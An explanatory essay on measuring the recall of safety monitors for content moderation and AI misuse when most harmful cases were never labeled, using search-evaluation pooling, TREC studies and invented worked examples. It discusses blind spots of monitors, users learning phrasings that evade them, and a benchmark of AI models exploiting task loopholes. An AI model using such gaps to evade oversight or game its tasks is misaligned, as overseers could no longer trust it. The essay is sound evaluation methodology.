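# Evaluating safety monitors when most harmful cases were never labeled

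## What recall means for a monitor, and why labeled sets hide misses

A monitor is a system that reads content or conversations and flags some as harmful. Social networks run monitors on posts to find threats or hate speech, and AI companies run them on chats to find people who want help with, for example, fraud or weapons. A written policy defines what counts as harmful, and an item that violates the policy is a harmful case whether or not anyone has noticed it.

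Unnoticed harmful cases cause most of the difficulty in evaluating monitors. An evaluator scores a monitor by comparing its flags with labels, which are decisions, traditionally made by human reviewers, about which items are harmful. Having people label everything would cost too much, so the labels tend to cover items that somebody had a reason to look at, often because an earlier monitor had flagged them. A harmful case that no one found has no label and is left out of the score. This affects recall most, which is the share of all harmful cases that the monitor flags. Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and much of what they learned applies to monitors.

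### Four counts and what they cost

Take an invented population of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. Monitor A flags 2,000 conversations, and 600 of those are harmful cases. Every conversation then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 600 | b = 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | c = 400 | d = 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

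Cleverdon and Keen, two pioneers of search evaluation, drew up the same table for documents that a search did or did not retrieve, as Sanderson (2010) recounts in the survey *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*. The usual measures are ratios of its cells:

- Precision is a / (a + b), the share of the monitor's flags that are harmful cases. For A it is 600 / 2,000, or 30%.
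- Recall is a / (a + c). For A it is 600 / 1,000, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is b / (b + d), the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Search researchers call it fallout. For A it is 1,400 / 999,000, or 0.14%.
- Prevalence is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), the share of all items that are harmful. Here it is 0.1%.

About 70% of A's flags are wrong, even though its false positive rate is only 0.14%. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even that rate produces more false flags than there are harmful conversations. Prevalence can also be measured by views instead of items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) defines it as the fraction of user views that went to violating content on a given day, so a harmful post with a million views counts a million times as much as a harmful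 post with one.

Precision and recall both use the count a. Precision also requires b, which is in the flagged row with a, so the evaluator can calculate precision by labeling all 2,000 flagged conversations, or get a decent estimate by labeling a sample of them. Recall requires c, the number of misses, and these are scattered among the 998,000 conversations the monitor didn't flag, at a rate of about one in every 2,500. Sanderson cites an estimate that people who label search results make two judgments a minute. At that speed, one person could label A's flagged conversations in about two working days but would need a little over a thousand to label the rest.

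*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content-moderation records, states the general rule that measuring recall requires finding violations among the items that stayed up. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of a social network, used different samples for precision and recall. It estimated precision at 84% from 1,000 posts that the service had already flagged, but it needed a random sample of the whole stream to estimate recall at 22%.

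An LLM judge, a large language model that labels items in place of a human reviewer, makes labels far cheaper. But a model that labels every conversation is itself a monitor, and somebody still has to measure its misses and false flags.

### How search researchers met the problem

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, use test collections for their experiments. A test collection has documents, topics and relevance labels. A topic is a written statement of what a searcher wants, for instance reports on how textile imports have affected the US textile industry. The labels record which documents are relevant to which topic. A researcher feeds the topics to a search system, collects the results (a "run") and scores them against the labels.

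In the early retrieval collections, every document was labeled for every question. For Cranfield II, which Cleverdon built in the early 1960s, students checked all 1,400 documents against all 221 questions, roughly 300,000 pairings. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, call this the completeness assumption. When it holds, the evaluator knows the number of misses and can calculate recall directly.

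Judging every document became impractical fairly soon. By the mid-1970s commercial systems routinely searched hundreds of thousands of documents, while test collections were orders of magnitude smaller. Sanderson attributes their small size largely to researchers' insistence on knowing the total number of relevant documents. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a method they called pooling, in which assessors would judge only the documents found by a variety of independent searches.

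The proposal became established with TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. Its organizers saw that if they supplied documents and topics free or at low cost, research groups would run their own systems on them and send back results that could form the pool. For each topic, the organizers merged the top 100 documents from each contributing run and sorted them by identification number, so that a document's rank could not sway the assessor. An assessor then read every document in the pool, and all documents outside it counted as irrelevant.

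The TREC-8 collection from 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022). Its 41 participants submitted 129 runs, 71 of which contributed to the pools of documents to be judged. Assessors made 86,830 judgments. Labeling every document for every topic would have taken about 26 million, so they judged about one document-topic pair in 300.

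The last step, which treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant, is the one that matters for monitors. Buckley and Voorhees point out that the standard measures treat a document nobody read the same as one an assessor read and rejected. The justification is that the top results of many good and varied systems should contain most of the relevant documents. Researchers knew early on that pools still missed a substantial share of them. Donna Harman, who headed TREC, examined the documents at ranks 101 to 200 and found 11% more relevant ones in a sample from the second TREC collection and 21% more in the third, which she considered acceptable. From later work of the same kind, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues conclude in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007) that pooled collections probably overestimate recall in general.

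Harman's tolerance of overestimated recall makes sense for TREC, where researchers mainly wanted to know which of two search systems was better. They could accept recall figures that were too high, as long as all were too high by the same factor. Someone responsible for a monitor usually wants the figure itself, to estimate how much harm gets through, so the same overestimates are a defect in a safety evaluation.

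Pooling is still the usual way to build a test collection, though people now judge fewer of the documents. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used people to judge the top three documents of each run and a language model to judge those ranked four to ten. They kept people for the top ranks partly because of a risk of circularity. In a 2024 TREC track, one group reordered pooled documents with a language model prompted to judge relevance. Its run came 5th when another language model did the judging and 28th when people did.

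### From search to monitoring

In monitoring terms, a topic is a policy, a document is a conversation or a post, "retrieved" means "flagged" and "relevant" means "harmful". Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) drew this connection in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, arguing that hate speech, like relevance, is both rare and subjective. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older hate-speech datasets and ran them over a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that scored above a threshold on any of the resulting models went into a pool, and annotators labeled a random selection from it. About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful, compared with under 3% of Twitter posts overall.

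The match is loose in places. A search engine returns a ranking, so the organizers of a test can choose how far down to read, and can read a bit further to see what they missed, as Harman did. Many monitors give only a yes or no at a fixed threshold. The pool is then whatever the contributing monitors flagged, and there is no rank 101 to check. (If a monitor does produce scores, an evaluator can lower the threshold for labeling purposes.)

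TREC also averaged its results over fifty topics, and its staff threw out candidate topics with too many or too few relevant documents. A company has only a few policies and cannot discard the one whose violations are rarest. If the labels for that policy are lopsided, the company doesn't have 49 other policies to average out the error.

Some of the people whose conversations a monitor reads hope to evade it, and they can learn which phrasings get through. The cases that older monitors missed may then differ from the ones they caught in exactly the respects that a new monitor was built to handle. Experiments on news articles don't show how large this effect is, because news articles aren't written to evade search engines. The effect seems more likely to make the bias worse than better.

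### Three monitors and one pool

Two more monitors, B and C, each flag 2,000 conversations in the same invented population. B catches 500 harmful cases and C catches 650, so C has the highest precision and recall of the three monitors. A and B have 350 harmful cases in common. If the company ran A and B first, and reviewers correctly labeled everything either one flagged, the labeled pool would contain 600 + 500 − 350 = 750 harmful cases.

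C arrives later. Of its 650 catches, 450 are in the pool and 200 are conversations that nobody has labeled. A further 50 harmful cases escaped all three monitors. The evaluator knows nothing of these 250, takes 750 as the total, and computes what may be called pooled recall:

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | True recall | Catches with a label | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60% | 600 | 80% |
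| B | 500 | 50% | 500 | 67% |
| C | 650 | 65% | 450 | 60% |

The best monitor comes last. Part of the distortion is in the denominator, which is 750 when it should be 1,000 and so raises every score by a third. On its own this would leave the order intact, as it does between A and B. But C also loses 200 catches from its numerator, because the evaluator has counted them as false flags. Both effects fit into one identity:

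pooled recall = true recall × (share of the monitor's catches that have labels) ÷ (share of all harmful cases that have labels)

For A this gives 60% × 1 ÷ 0.75 = 80%. For C it gives 65% × (450/650) ÷ 0.75 = 60%. Pooled recall is too high when the labeled share of a monitor's catches is larger than the labeled share of all harmful cases, and too low when it is smaller. All of a contributor's catches have labels, so its pooled recall can't be too low as long as those labels are correct. A newcomer's can be too high or too low. If 600 of C's 650 catches had been in the pool, it would have scored 80%, well above its true 65%. The two shares would tend to agree for every monitor only if the labeled cases were something like a random draw from all harmful cases, and flags from A and B are nothing like that.

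C's precision also falls, from 32.5% to 22.5%, if the evaluator treats unlabeled flags as false. To fix this, reviewers need only label the rest of C's flags. That brings the number of known harmful cases to 950, and recall becomes 63% for A, 53% for B and 68% for C. These figures rank the monitors correctly, but they are still too high because they leave out the 50 harmful cases that no monitor flagged. That number is known only because the population is invented. A real evaluator could be missing 50 cases or 5,000, and could not find out how many by labeling flags.

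### How often the pool misleads

Monitor C has a fairly close counterpart in TREC-COVID, a 2020 exercise in searching the scientific literature on the pandemic. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, 2020) describes a run that merged the results of ten hand-written queries per topic. The organizers built the first-round pool from only the top seven documents in one run per group. This was its group's second run, so it contributed nothing to the pool. It ranked 65th of 143 on a measure that gives most weight to the top few results, but rose to 30th after later rounds added more labels. It was an extreme case, and most runs moved only modestly. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), the overview of the exercise, states that there is no known way to tell how shallow is too shallow for a pool without getting more judgments.

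The bias can favor a whole family of methods. *BEIR* (2021), a widely used retrieval benchmark, labeled 980 query-document pairs that had no label in its TREC-COVID collection. Scores rose across the tested models, but one method that builds on keyword matching rose only from 0.713 to 0.714. *BEIR* concluded that the original pool leaned toward keyword systems even though many different groups had contributed. For each of six model families, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across three datasets and none in a fourth. Having an LLM judge label each newcomer's documents, the same repair as for C, removed all 19 errors.

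Voorhees and colleagues found contrary evidence in an experiment on TREC-8. Yilmaz and Mitra (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, had warned from simulations that pools built only from traditional systems could be unfair to neural ones. Voorhees and colleagues tested this with five new runs, three of them neural, and older runs that had never contributed to a pool. Assessors read 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant ones. Rankings of all 134 runs under the old and the expanded labels were nearly identical, with a correlation above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means the same order. They grant that only judging every document could rule out the collection being unfair to some future system, but they consider this unlikely.

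Adding many missing labels doesn't always change which system scores best, either. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) added new relevance judgments to a collection of arguments, and over 78% of the newly judged query-argument pairs were relevant. With the new judgments included, an older keyword method still beat the neural systems.

TREC-8's reliability took a lot of work, though. Its pools drew on the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, and it had manual runs, in which people worked on the searches themselves. The manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents. A pool made from the flags of two monitors has nothing comparable, so TREC-8's favorable result gives little reason to trust it.

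Such a pool also misses more when the collection is large. Buckley and colleagues studied a TREC collection of 1,033,461 news articles, about as many items as in the invented population. Its pool held the top 55 documents per topic from each of 50 fairly varied runs. So many articles contained the words of the topic's title that they crowded other relevant articles out of the pool. One run, which built its queries from articles known to be relevant in an older collection, contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 had contributed. Without those labels, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. Harmful conversations that use the obvious words could fill a pool of flags in the same way.

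## How labeled sets are built and which harmful cases they leave out

An evaluator who inherits a labeled set usually gets the items and their labels but no record of why those items were chosen for review. Recall estimates depend heavily on how the items were chosen, so the evaluator should first trace each label back to whatever selected the item. The evaluator should note how the item was selected, the date, the version and threshold of any monitor involved and, for randomly sampled items, the probability of selection. Items whose history nobody can reconstruct belong in a separate group. They may still be useful as examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating recall.

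Most labels arrive by one of five routes, and large sets often mix several of them.

| Route | What it finds | What it leaves out | How the gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Harm that uses known words | Implied, coded or new wording | Nearly every harmful item contains a listed word |
| Flags of an earlier monitor | Harm resembling that monitor's training data | Anything it scored below its threshold | No labeled item has a low score from the old monitor |
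| User reports | Harm that bothers someone who sees it | Harm without an unwilling witness | Labels cluster in public disputes |
| Written or generated cases | Harm that the writers thought of | Harm they didn't think of, and unclear cases | Around half the set is harmful |
| Random sample | All kinds, in proportion | Rare kinds, by bad luck | Very few harmful items for the money |

User reports work badly for chats with an AI model. Someone who asks a model for help with fraud has no reason to report the conversation, and usually nobody else is in it.

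Labels taken from a platform's removal records can miss most of the harmful posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and checked which were still online five months later. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Account suspensions, the only removals that were certainly Twitter's doing, covered 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Depending on the statistical controls, hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, while scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. An evaluator who used the missing tweets as the set of harmful cases would find only about a fifth of the hateful ones, and most of those probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to their hatefulness.

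Written test cases have a different weakness, because selecting for clear labels can exclude borderline cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that look for misbehavior by AI models, using 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response. In the hardest category to detect, where a model exploits loopholes in its task, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if two experts agreed on it and a clear harmless counterpart existed. This makes the labels trustworthy but removes the borderline cases, where a monitor seems most likely to fail. They also trained a small model on 153,581 examples of misbehavior that were fairly easy to construct. It improved mainly on similar misbehavior, and the gains didn't reliably carry over to subtler kinds.

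### Keyword lists, and what pooling adds

Most older hate-speech sets came from keyword filters, which save money because a larger share of what annotators read is hateful. One set built this way was 31% hateful. But Rahman and colleagues point out that one user wrote 96% of its racist tweets and another wrote 44% of its sexist ones. A monitor could therefore do well on such a set by recognizing those two users.

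Their alternative was the pooling method from the previous section. They had first tried labeling only the tweets their models ranked highest, but these contained less varied hate, so they labeled a random sample of all tweets above a score threshold. Lowering the threshold yields more varied hate but requires labeling more tweets for each hateful one found.

To compare the breadth of different sets, they counted hateful tweets with and without words from a list of known hate words:

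relative coverage = 100 × (hateful tweets without a listed word) ÷ (hateful tweets with one)

The pooled set scored 14.6%, meaning that it has about 15 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one. The best earlier set, which combined keyword search with random sampling, scored 10.4%, and the sets built purely from keywords scored zero by construction. These percentages don't measure recall. Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for Twitter as a whole, so although the pooled set is broader than earlier ones, it is unclear how much of the missing hate it captures. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the classifiers used to select the pool were trained on older datasets. The set excludes any hate that none of these models scored above the threshold.

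They then trained three existing model designs on 80% of the new set and tested them on the rest. The best, based on the language model BERT, caught 55% of the hateful tweets that contained a listed word and 27% of those that didn't. For the other two, the share caught fell from 34% to 7% and from 31% to 13%. Only 15 hateful tweets in the test portion lacked a listed word, so BERT's 27% is 4 out of 15, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 52%. All three models caught a smaller share of the tweets without a listed word, so a real drop is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

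The same work tested active learning, in which a classifier repeatedly picks the next tweet to label and learns from the result. Active learning found around 80% of the hateful tweets in the pool with half the labeling effort, but the experiment didn't include tweets outside the pool.

### Why a label is missing

Recall estimated from labeled cases can be biased if harmful cases went unlabeled for reasons related to how hard they are to catch.

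Sometimes whether a case gets labeled has nothing to do with the case itself. If reviewers work through a shuffled queue until the money runs out, the harmful cases they reach are a random sample of all the harmful cases. Recall measured on that sample is right on average, but has more sampling error than if every case had been labeled. In the set from Rahman and colleagues, this applies inside the pool, where a random draw decided which cases were labeled, but not outside it.

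More often, the chance that a conversation gets labeled depends on recorded information, typically the score from an older monitor. Suppose reviewers read every conversation that scored above 0.8 and one in twenty of the rest. Low-scoring harm is then underrepresented by a known amount, and the evaluator can correct for this by giving each low-scoring label extra weight (the section on sampling what the monitor did not flag has the formulas). If reviewers read nothing below 0.8, weighting can't correct the gap because there are no low-scoring labels to weight.

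The worst case is when harmful conversations go unlabeled because they are subtle, and no field in the data records which ones are subtle. Suppose 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations are blatant and 300 are subtle. A new monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 69%. If labels cover 80% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, the labeled set contains 590 harmful cases, the monitor catches 510 of them, and its measured recall is 86%. An evaluator can correct this estimate only if they know which cases are subtle, by dividing each group's catches by its chance of being labeled: 504 / 0.8 + 6 / 0.1 = 690, or 69% of 1,000.

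(Statisticians call these three situations "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". The middle name is unfortunate, because it covers labels that depend on a recorded score.)

An experiment in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* shows that classifier scores can help evaluators find some unlabeled harmful posts but not others. The researchers took 336 image posts that the service had labeled and found the most similar unlabeled post for each. They ran the unlabeled posts through a public version of Bluesky's rules, which turn scores from a commercial image classifier into labels. The rules flagged 47 posts, and annotators judged 36 of the other 289 to be unsafe. For 22 of the 36, the classifier had given a relevant category a score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. An evaluator with access to the scores could find such posts by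 sampling just below the threshold. For the other 14, the only high scores were in categories that the rules ignore, so this sampling would have missed them.

Lost recall is a share of all harmful posts, but the audit's 36 out of 336, or 10.7%, is a share of posts that resemble known harm, most of them harmless. The figure therefore doesn't establish a lower bound on lost recall, although the audit describes it as one.

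### HateDay, and how much of its result is rarity

A random sample avoids the selection problem, if the evaluator can afford to label one. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, used the same day of tweets. It drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all, and three annotators labeled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

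Researchers tested publicly available hate-speech models, two small general-purpose language models, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of examples that are hateful. The mean score was 87.2% on functional tests (short examples written to probe known difficulties), 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on random tweets. They conclude that the usual evaluations greatly overestimate real-world performance.

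For precision this is clearly right. Whether the models also miss kinds of hate that academic datasets lack is another matter, because average precision falls when harm gets rarer even if the model handles every individual item exactly as before. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the relationship:

precision = recall ÷ (recall + false positive rate ÷ r)

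Here r is the number of harmful items per harmless item. Rearranging gives a form that is easier to use:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = r × recall ÷ false positive rate

If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, the odds that a flag is correct are proportional to r, the ratio of hateful to non-hateful items. In a dataset where 20% of items are hateful, r is 0.25. If only 0.7% are hateful, r is about 0.007, and the odds are about 35 times lower.

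The rarity of hateful tweets could by itself explain the whole fall in average precision in HateDay, so the three averages are not evidence that the models miss unfamiliar kinds of hate. For a rough estimate, suppose a model had 40% precision at every level of recall on a dataset that was 20% hateful. On tweets that were 0.7% hateful, the same model would have about 2% precision. Real precision varies with recall, and average precision falls less for a model that is very precise at the top of its ranking. If precision on the first dataset were 95% over the first 40% of recall and close to zero after that, average precision would be about 40% on that dataset and about 14% on the tweets. The observed 9.4% lies between 2% and 14%.

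The datasets differ in more than how rare harmful posts are. In English, Perspective's score fell from 58.9% on academic data to 10.1% on random tweets. In French it fell only from 40.1% to 37.7%, far less than rarity should have caused, so its ranking must have been better on the random tweets. This is probably because the harmless posts in academic datasets were often selected for containing suspicious words, while most random tweets are about unrelated things and are easy to dismiss.

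The formula also explains part of the drop in performance that Rahman and colleagues found. They emphasized the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. BERT's F1 score fell from 48% on tweets with listed words to 27% on tweets without them, but 19% of the first group were hateful, compared with 5% of the second. If both groups had been 19% hateful, the second F1 score would have been about 37%, so about half the drop comes from hateful tweets being rarer in the second group. Recall is measured only on hateful tweets, so their rarity doesn't explain its fall from 55% to 27%.

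*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes comparing precision across datasets by recalculating it at a common prevalence. The method multiplies each dataset's ratio of harmless to harmful items by the factor that brings it to a chosen reference level. This corrects for differences in how rare harmful items are, but not for differences in how hard the harmless items are to classify.

HateDay examines the kinds of hate that models miss. It counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best model for that language or country ranked it outside the top 1% of tweets. Hate aimed at political groups was overrepresented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and hate based on gender in 7. Hate based on religion was underrepresented in 10 and hate based on race in 8. Academic datasets have tended to neglect political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. Tweets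 on which the three annotators had disagreed were also more common among the misses, so tweets that are hard for models to classify tend to be hard for people too. Even in a random sample, reviewers can therefore label harmful cases as harmless.

They also found that models did better where the targets covered by academic datasets more closely matched the targets of real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 12 points and performance is again measured by average precision, which rises with prevalence. India had both a good match and by far the most hate. The number of hateful tweets per sample also ranged from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, which adds noise.

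HateDay tested models from August 2024 or earlier. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues added GPT-5.1, since superseded, which caught much of the hate but with very low precision. No model in the study combined high precision with high recall. In the study's larger sample, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a lower rate than in HateDay, probably in part because annotators applied Twitter's own policy instead of the researchers' definition. The measured rate of harm, and therefore how much a monitor is found to miss, depends on whose policy the annotators apply.

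The newer study's results also help separate the effect of rarity from that of poor ranking. With the best model for each language, about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A threshold at that point would give roughly 50% recall, a 3% false positive rate and under 5% precision. On a dataset that was 20% hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give about 80% precision. So the models rank hate quite well, and rarity explains most of the poor precision. But that threshold would still miss about half of hateful tweets, whatever the prevalence.

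### What the Bluesky audit counted

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can compare them with a random sample of posts. The audit's recall of 22% rests on 27 posts that its annotators judged harmful out of 1,000. Bluesky had labeled six of them. Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, show how little 27 posts can settle:

| Kind of harm | Judged harmful | Labeled by Bluesky | Recall | 95% interval |
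|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled mostly by software (such as sexual or graphic images) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Labeled mostly by people (such as threats, intolerance or rudeness) | 17 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 18% |
| All | 27 | 6 | 22% | 11% to 41% |

By the same method, between 1.9% and 3.9% of all posts were harmful. The zero in the second row is to be expected with user reports, since moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or that have otherwise come to their attention.

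The audit's precision of 0.837 is an average across categories, because the researchers took about 111 posts from each of nine categories. The categories differ greatly in size, with pornography accounting for about 7.4 million of the labels from 2025 and threats for fewer than 12,000. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises precision to about 0.95, which is the estimate for an average label.

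The annotators may not have judged posts as Bluesky's policy intends. Two of the audit's coauthors labeled each post, and a third broke ties. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less with Bluesky's moderators on some labels, accepting only 51% of the posts labeled rude and 67% of those labeled intolerant. Most of these posts were replies, which the annotators saw without the surrounding conversation. If the missing context also led them to pass over harmful replies in the random sample, Bluesky's true recall is below 22%.

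The annotators may also have counted as unsafe some posts that Bluesky's moderators would have left alone. The audit's unsafe categories include nudity and sexual art, which Bluesky shows by default. If moderators would have accepted 10 of the 21 unlabeled posts, recall would be 6 out of 17, or 35%. If the annotators overlooked 10 harmful posts among the 973 they judged safe, it would be 6 out of 37, or 16%. Most harmful posts went unlabeled on either assumption, but uncertainty about what counts as harmful matters nearly as much as sampling error.

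### Test sets for misuse monitors

Random samples are much less practical for misuse of language models. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a sample the size of Bluesky's would contain one harmful case on average, and serious misuse may be far rarer. Developers therefore assemble test sets in which harm is common. Two test sets from late 2026 are examples.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested monitors on 6,282 traces, which are records of an AI agent's whole interaction with a user and its tools. Of these, 2,828 (45%) contain harm. About half the traces (3,277) come from deployment, 2,145 from an automated system that generates misuse attempts, and 860 from outside vendors. An LLM judge labeled passages by working through a fixed graph of policy questions, and it left a passage unlabeled if different paths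 through the graph led to different answers. The evaluation excludes these passages, which are few but by definition unclear. The judge also seems to have missed some harm. When the researchers read passages in harmful traces that their monitor had flagged and the judge had labeled harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

The deployment traces can't be a random sample of live traffic, because their harmful share also works out to about 45%, and ordinary traffic is surely not 45% cyber misuse. Some process picked these traces, so recall on them measures detection only of harm that process could find. Even so, the monitor at its stricter setting caught 72.7% of harmful deployment traces, compared with 92.1% of harmful generated ones. The overall figure of 80.2% therefore depends on the mix, and a set with a larger share of generated traces would have produced a higher number.

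Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, generated nearly all of their data. In 1,747 of their roughly 6,200 traces, the harm or a matched harmless request comes from the user. In 2,828, it comes from outside content that the agent reads, and in 1,644, the agent refuses to go along with the user. About half of the traces are harmful. The starting points came from earlier benchmarks, but a single model, Gemma 4, completed every trace and simulated the tool outputs it needed. A monitor could do well partly by learning that model's habits, so Pramod and colleagues repeated some tests with other models as monitors, though this doesn't add variety to the traces. They note that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark, and that their results probably overestimate actual safety.

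Precision on such sets is almost no guide to precision on live traffic. The monitor from Alfano and colleagues flagged 72.7% of the harmful deployment traces and 1.3% of the harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags were correct. If one live trace in 10,000 were harmful and both rates held, about 0.5% of its flags would be correct. But the rates might not hold, since the monitor flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At that rate, closer to 7% of its flags on live traffic would be correct.

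Recall carries over better because it doesn't depend on how rare harm is, but it does depend on the mix of kinds of harm. Live recall is the average of the monitor's recall on each kind, weighted by that kind's share of live harm. A test set can provide recall for the kinds it contains, if its examples resemble live ones, but it can't provide the shares or the recall for kinds that nobody thought to include. For example, a monitor might catch 93% of the harm in a test set that lacks the kinds making up 30% of live harm. If the 93% holds for the rest of live harm, live recall could be anywhere from 65%, if the monitor misses all of the missing kinds, to 95%, if it catches them all.

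A poor result on a labeled test set is easier to use than a good one. A monitor that misses half the test examples of one kind of harm will probably miss many live cases too, especially if people wrote the examples to be clear. Developers can act on that result without knowing how common that kind of harm is.

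## Testing whether a labeled set is unfair to a new monitor

If evaluators know which monitor brought each labeled case to the reviewers, they can estimate how much missing labels would lower a new monitor's score. They do this by treating one of the old monitors as if it were new. Search researchers call this the "leave out uniques" test, or leave-out test for short.

### How the leave-out test works

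The evaluator needs a list of every monitor that flagged each labeled harmful case. If nobody kept the logs, they can rerun the old monitors on the labeled items. The steps are then:

1. Choose one monitor and find the harmful cases that reached reviewers only because that monitor flagged them.
2. Remove those labels, so that the cases count as harmless like any other unlabeled item.
3. Rescore every monitor, and record the change in the chosen monitor's score and rank.
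4. Put the labels back and repeat with the next monitor.

Suppose the set has *P* known harmful cases, the chosen monitor catches *a* of them, and *u* of those have labels only because of it. Removing those *u* cases lowers its pooled recall from *a* / *P* to (*a* − *u*) / (*P* − *u*). The recall of another monitor that catches *b* cases rises from *b* / *P* to *b* / (*P* − *u*), because the removed cases, which it missed, no longer count in the denominator.

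In the invented population from the first section, the evaluator can run this test before monitor C exists. Monitors A and B contributed 750 harmful cases. A alone flagged 250 of them, and B alone flagged 150.

| Labels removed | A's pooled recall | B's pooled recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600/750 = 80% | 500/750 = 67% |
| The 250 that only A found | 350/500 = 70% | 500/500 = 100% |
| The 150 that only B found | 600/600 = 100% | 350/600 = 58% |

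Each of the two monitors loses an eighth of its score when the leave-out test treats it as new, and A, the better of the two, drops to last place. This is a fair indication of what happens to C, which ranks last until reviewers label the 200 cases only it found, and then ranks first. Its pooled recall is then 68%, compared with a true recall of 65%. The test can't reveal the 50 harmful cases behind the remaining gap, because it works by removing labels and those cases were never labeled.

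If an active-learning system chose what to label, the test needs to repeat the selection process as well as delete labels, because each label influenced which items the system picked next. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes such a collection. Its organizers removed each team's unique finds from the starting pool and then simulated the whole selection process, ten times for each of 11 teams and ten times with nothing removed. Runs that changed rank moved only modestly.

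### Leaving out whole families

Suppose the company's second monitor is a retrained copy of A instead of B. The copy also catches 600 harmful cases, 590 of which A caught too. The pool now holds 610 harmful cases, and each monitor has a pooled recall of 98.4%. If the cases that only one monitor caught are removed from the pool, that monitor's recall is 98.3%. Recall barely changes, so the set passes the test, even though each monitor misses 40% of all harmful cases.

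Adding B to this pool wouldn't fix the test for A, because A's copy would still preserve nearly all of A's labels. The evaluator has to leave out A and its copy together. TREC has the same problem because research groups often submit several versions of one system, so its staff usually remove everything that only one group found. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), on a track for searching across languages, reports one test that left out a single run at a time and another that left out whole teams. The ranking hardly changed in the first test (a correlation close to 0.99). The organizers considered the second harsher but more adequate, and judged that the collection still passed.

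Monitors from different vendors can still be related. Two monitors belong in the same family if they use the same base model, training data or keyword list, or if one was trained on the other's flags.

No way of grouping contributors helps if they all have the same blind spot, because none of them found the missing cases and the evaluator has no labels to remove. Voorhees and colleagues call these missing cases the "unknown unknowns". A set can therefore pass the test and still be unfair, though any problem the test detects is real.

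### What the test has found on search collections

The test goes back to *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998), a study of early TREC collections. Zobel found that comparisons between systems were reliable, but that recall was overestimated and many relevant documents had probably never been found. According to *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010), Zobel estimated that up to half of the relevant documents were missing.

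These findings are compatible because the missing relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, according to NIST's summary of the study. An even spread lowers every system's count of catches by a similar proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The missing documents were spread very unevenly across topics, though, which is a bigger problem for a company because it has only a few policies to average over.

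Buckley and colleagues collected results for later collections. The figures below are percentage changes in average precision, averaged over topics.

| Collection | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 news | 2.2% | |
| TREC-5 news | 0.5% | |
| TREC-8 news | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| TREC-9 web | 1.1% | |
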